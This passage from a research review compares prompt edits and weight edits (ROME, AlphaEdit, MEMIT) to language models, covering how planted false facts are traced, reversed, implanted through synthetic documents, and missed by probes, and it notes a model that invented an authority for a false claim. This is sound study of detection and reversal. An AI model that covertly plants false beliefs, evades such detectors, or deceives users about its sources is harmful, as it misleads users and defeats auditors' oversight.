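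Asking the model for its prompt is less reliable. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its prompt, citing secret instructions. Willison later noted that the apparent refusal might have been a display error. When another user obtained prompt text, Willison could not rule out that the model had found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

Without publishing every prompt, a developer could let outsiders check later disclosures by attaching a cryptographic fingerprint to each answer. The fingerprint would be a short code computed from the full input and a random value. A regulator or court that later obtained both could recompute the code and check that it matched the user's copy. Until then, the fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the prompt. The check would work only if the developer computed the fingerprint from the text that the model actually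 received.

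## Comparison with edits to the weights

If an auditor removes all the added text from a prompt and the model still answers "English" when asked for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, someone may have edited the weights instead. Weight edits often use the same CounterFact records as in-context edits, so researchers can compare how to undo each kind, how long it lasts and what evidence it leaves.

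### How a rank-one edit changes a layer

ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced along with CounterFact, changes one matrix in one middle layer. The matrix, $W_V$, belongs to the part of the layer that works on one token position at a time. That part computes a long vector $z$ from its input and multiplies it by $W_V$. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, write the edit as the addition of a rank-one matrix, the product of one column $u$ and one row $v^\top$:

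$$W_V' = W_V + u v^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z W_V' = z W_V + (z u)\, v^\top$$

The number $zu$ measures how well the input matches $u$. ROME sets $u$ so that this number is large at the last token of Darrieux's name and small for most other subjects, and it sets $v$ to make "English" likely. In GPT-J, $W_V$ has about 67 million entries, but $u$ and $v$ together have 20,480.

After this edit, the bare query produces "English", so there is no editing text to delete. The guarantee that deletion restores the original answer no longer applies, because it depends on fixed weights. Restoring a saved copy of $W_V$ recovers the original distribution, and so does subtracting $uv^\top$, apart from rounding errors. Anyone can download a public model again, but an old copy lacks everything the model has learned since, and the user of a hosted model has no copy.

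### Reading the edited answer from the weights

In the tracing study, Youssef and colleagues assumed a defender who has the edited model but neither the original matrix nor any information about the edit. Their first method, EditScope, tries to recover the object of the edit, which is the edited answer. It gives the model five meaningless tokens as a fixed input, inserts an edited matrix, and trains other weights in one layer until the model outputs that edit's object. After training on 600 edited matrices, the model must output the objects of edits it has not seen.

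For ROME edits, EditScope identified the correct object in 99.4% of cases on GPT2-XL, 97.6% on GPT-J, 96.5% on Llama 3 and 91.2% on Qwen2.5. On relations absent from its training data, it still scored between 87 and 99.7%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since ROME makes the new object far more probable than the object of an ordinary fact. EditScope did much worse on edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer method that confines its changes to directions the model's existing knowledge barely uses, scoring 1.9% on GPT2-XL and 2.8% on Llama 3.

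Even a correct result identifies only the object, so a defender would learn that someone had inserted "English" but not that the edit concerned Darrieux. A separate classifier picked the correct relation from 30 options 65% of the time on GPT2-XL and 27% on Llama 3. An in-context edit is far easier to find for anyone who can see the full prompt, because the subject, relation and object are written out there.

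### Removing the strongest components

Their second method tries to restore the original answer. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size, from the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ down. If the edit dominates the largest pieces, dropping the first $k$ of them should remove it:

$$W_V' = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \sigma_i\, x_i y_i^\top, \qquad \tilde{W}^{(r,k)} = \sum_{i=k+1}^{r} \sigma_i\, x_i y_i^\top$$

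On GPT2-XL, the largest piece was nearly parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. On Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several pieces. Youssef and colleagues tried every $k$ up to 15 on 310 edits. The table shows results at the best setting for each model, with percentages for the answers and the average KL divergence from the original model's output.

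| Model | Pieces dropped | Original answers restored | Edited answers remaining | Divergence before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9 | 26.1 | 8.99 → 1.62 |

The score is the same matching accuracy that the group used for reversal tokens, and the two methods score almost the same on GPT-J. Dropping pieces needs no training and no example of an edit, and Llama 3 did no worse on six standard language tasks. But the method is better at removing edits than at restoring the original answers. On Llama 3, about 14% of outputs matched neither the edited answer nor the original one.

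First-token scoring also counts some outputs as successes when the full answers differ. For example, when asked about the athlete Tim Tebow, the original Llama 3 continued "for the New York Mets" and the repaired one continued "for the New York Jets".

The right $k$ also depends on the editing method. AlphaEdit required dropping 475 pieces from each edited matrix on GPT2-XL and 2,162 on Llama 3 to reach recovery rates of 81% and 64%. With MEMIT, which spreads each edit over several layers, the best rates were 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. A defender who does not know the method would have to guess $k$, and would lack the original answers needed to check the guess.

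### Undoing chosen edits and keeping others

Like a reversal token, dropping the top pieces cancels correct updates along with false ones. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, tried to separate the two. They suspected that each edit occupies only a few entries of the large pieces, so they attached an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 to every entry:

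$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + (X_r \odot G_x)\, \Sigma_r\, (Y_r \odot G_y)^\top$$

Here $X_r$, $\Sigma_r$ and $Y_r$ hold the $r$ largest pieces, $W_{\text{res}}$ is the rest of the matrix, and $G_x$ and $G_y$ contain the gates. A gate near 0 shrinks its entry, and a gate near 1 barely changes it. The method then rescales each vector to its original length.

Training adjusts the gates on rephrased questions about the chosen facts. The original model is unavailable, so the target is the output of a model with all the large pieces removed. A second loss term penalises changes at every token except the last in the subject's name. Without that term, the intervention removed most of the other edits on GPT2-XL, where the share of unchanged outputs on CounterFact fell from 74% to 23%.

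Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits and then reversed 50 of them. They compared their method with removing all large pieces and with "re-editing", which uses AlphaEdit to push the chosen facts back towards the same target. The table shows the percentage of chosen facts whose output matches the original model's, and the percentage of other edits whose output stays the same, for ROME edits on Llama 3.

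| Method | CounterFact, chosen | CounterFact, others | zsRE, chosen | zsRE, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 28 | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| All large pieces removed | 79 | 31 | 79 | 4 |
| Re-editing | 76 | 91 | 61 | 86 |
| Gated shrinkage | 76 | 84 | 73 | 87 |

The first row starts at 28% on CounterFact because the questions are paraphrases, and some edits never carried over to them. Relative to that baseline, gated shrinkage is clearly selective. Its advantage over re-editing is less clear. For most combinations of model and method, re-editing kept more of the other edits than gated shrinkage did on CounterFact but fewer on zsRE. Both did worse when the edits came from AlphaEdit. For AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, gated shrinkage matched the original model on 50% of the chosen facts and preserved 57% of the others.

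The method also requires knowing which facts to reverse. Jiang and colleagues leave identifying them to a separate detector and did not test what happens when the detector is wrong.

No published prompt method lets someone who cannot change the earlier text reverse one edit and keep the rest. Reversal tokens and steering do not distinguish between edits, and a retraction can name a single statement but seldom works fully. Someone who can edit the prompt can easily delete one false sentence from a list of a hundred corrections and leave the other 99 in place.

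A selective reversal token may still be possible. Researchers could train one on prompts that contain several edits, with the name of one subject placed after the token. Training would reward the model for restoring that subject's original answer while giving the edited answers for the other subjects. The persuasion-token experiments already used prompts with five or ten unrelated edits, so much of the training data exists.

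### Reverting an edit with a second edit

A simpler approach for someone who knows the original fact is to edit it back in. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026), in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, applied an edit to GPT2-XL or GPT-J, then applied the same method again with the two objects swapped, replacing French with English and then English with French, without restoring any saved weights.

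After the second ROME edit, the true object was more probable than the false one on 99.9% of exact questions in both models, and on 96.1% of paraphrases in GPT2-XL and 97.9% in GPT-J. Neighbouring facts recovered somewhat, and in GPT-J the share on which the true object was still more probable rose from 79.0% to 83.9%.

Caddeo and colleagues interpret this as substantial reversibility, but a model returned to its original state would score lower than 99.9%, because unedited GPT-J prefers the false object in about one record in six. The second edit corrects those errors instead of restoring them. Restating the true fact in a prompt would have much the same effect.

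The second edit can also damage the model, whereas deleting a sentence from a prompt carries no comparable risk. Caddeo and colleagues measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In at least 95% of cases it changed by less than 0.2%. In the worst cases on GPT-J, however, it rose to 1,204 times the original value after a first edit and to more than 1.2 million times the original after a second. On GPT2-XL, 0.4% of models collapsed in this way at each stage. MEMIT produced no collapses.

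### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

On short questions, a single sentence in the prompt changes the answer as reliably as a weight edit does. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether models also use an implanted fact in other tasks and defend it when challenged. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), ranging from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

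The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split each story into single statements and applied AlphaEdit. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

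One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test generalisation, Slocum and colleagues asked models for code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Prompted models and models trained on documents used the false fact in most such tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting a single statement without its consequences.

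Belief in prompted facts fell substantially when the model was challenged, while belief in facts from document training mostly survived unless they contradicted basic knowledge. In one test, the model was told that it had learned something false and instructed to reason from first principles. Other tests had the model find the errors in a text that supported the false fact, or had Claude argue with it for four rounds.

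For prompted facts, the warning is in effect a reversal request in ordinary words, and it worked better than the results with small models suggest. A judge decided whether each response fitted the true or the false version and discarded ambiguous ones. A model that had only become unsure would therefore not count against the result, so the tests do not measure reversal in the strict sense. The prompts were also persuasive essays rather than IKE demonstrations. A variant with 20 example exchanges, which is closer to IKE, did better than pasting in a description of the false world but worse than the best essay.

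Measurements inside the model are harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's activations. When the prompt contained a false fact, these probes tended to classify the false statement as true and the original fact as false. By this test alone, prompting appears to implant a false fact as deeply as training does.

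A stricter probe, whose training data included other implanted facts, still detected the falsehoods given in the prompt. It missed only the most plausible of the facts implanted by training on documents. Slocum and colleagues caution that detecting a difference does not prove the model disbelieves the implanted facts, since the probe may respond to some other peculiarity of implanted text. The original answer can evidently still be recovered even when a standard probe labels it false.

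Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured the effect of prompting on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They placed a false fact in a tag in the system prompt and counted a response as belief only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source, even in the reasoning. On simple questions, the unmodified model met this standard 9% of the time. The score was low in large part because responses that went along with a fact nearly always mentioned where it came from. A user who can read the reasoning would therefore often see the edit.

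Training can remove this warning sign. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned the model once on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact placed before it in the tag. When they tested the model with new facts, the belief rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In one response, the model invented an authority for the false claim and dismissed the true account as outdated.

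The result is a hybrid of the two kinds of edit. The habit of accepting tagged facts is in the weights, but each fact is still in the prompt, so removing it from the tag should remove the belief. These beliefs remained weaker under repeated challenge than those from training on a single fact. A further round of training, which penalised the model for citing the tag, raised some scores, but the gains are less convincing because the training optimised nearly the same quantity that the tests measure. Nobody appears to have tried a reversal token on such a model.

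### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

A weight edit is copied along with the model, including to copies that other developers train further. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested whether edits survive that training. Across 254 configurations, they edited models, fine-tuned them on unrelated reasoning tasks and checked the edits again. The table shows the success rate, in percent, of 1,000 edits from the zsRE dataset. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

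| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Most edits decayed after fine-tuning, but the amount depended heavily on the model and the kind of training. Fine-tuning is therefore a poor way to remove malicious edits, and it can also damage useful ones.

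The paper's success rates are safer to rely on than its headline figure, that up to 25.27% of successful edits later failed. That figure understates the losses in the table and is hard to reconcile with other results. For 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on GPT-J, one form of fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 66 points, yet the paper reports that no edits flipped from success to failure.

When fine-tuning did erase an edit, the model often did not return to its original answer. In one example, an edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". The Darrieux edit survived fine-tuning in one model, which still answered "English". In another model, the edit failed at first and the model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning on unrelated data it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that other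 edits made in the same batch had been suppressing the Darrieux edit.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, also found that models forget edited facts more readily than facts from their original training. Wen and Zhang found that freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning helped preserve edits, but Cheng and colleagues found the opposite. When they froze the edited layers of Llama 2 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, 60.3% of the edits survived, compared with 90.6% when they trained every layer. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each one. The studies used different fine-tuning objectives, which may explain the conflict, but it remains unclear what a developer should do to preserve edits.

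An in-context edit, such as a sentence in a system prompt, stays the same when the developer fine-tunes or replaces the model. It is still unknown whether the new model follows the edit as closely as the old one did, because both fine-tuning studies tested only edits to the weights.

### Prompt edits and weight edits side by side

| Kind of edit | What persists | What deletes it | Evidence it leaves | Who can reverse it |
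|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence or IKE prompt | The text, and any replies based on it | Cutting both and running the model afresh | Readable words in the full prompt | Whoever controls the prompt, with certainty; others only in part, through tokens, steering or requests |
| System prompt or saved memory | Text that enters later chats, even with a new model | Removing the stored text and everything derived from it | The stored text, plus a change log if the operator keeps one | The operator, or the user for memories she can see and delete |
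| Direct weight edit | Altered matrices in every copy of the model, though fine-tuning may weaken the edit | Restoring the original weights | No text; a strong trace in the weights with ROME, a faint one with AlphaEdit | Anyone with a clean copy, exactly; anyone with only the edited weights, approximately |
| Training on synthetic documents | Changes that withstand argument and scrutiny for most facts | Restoring weights from before the training | No text in the prompt; probes miss the most plausible facts | Whoever has the earlier weights |
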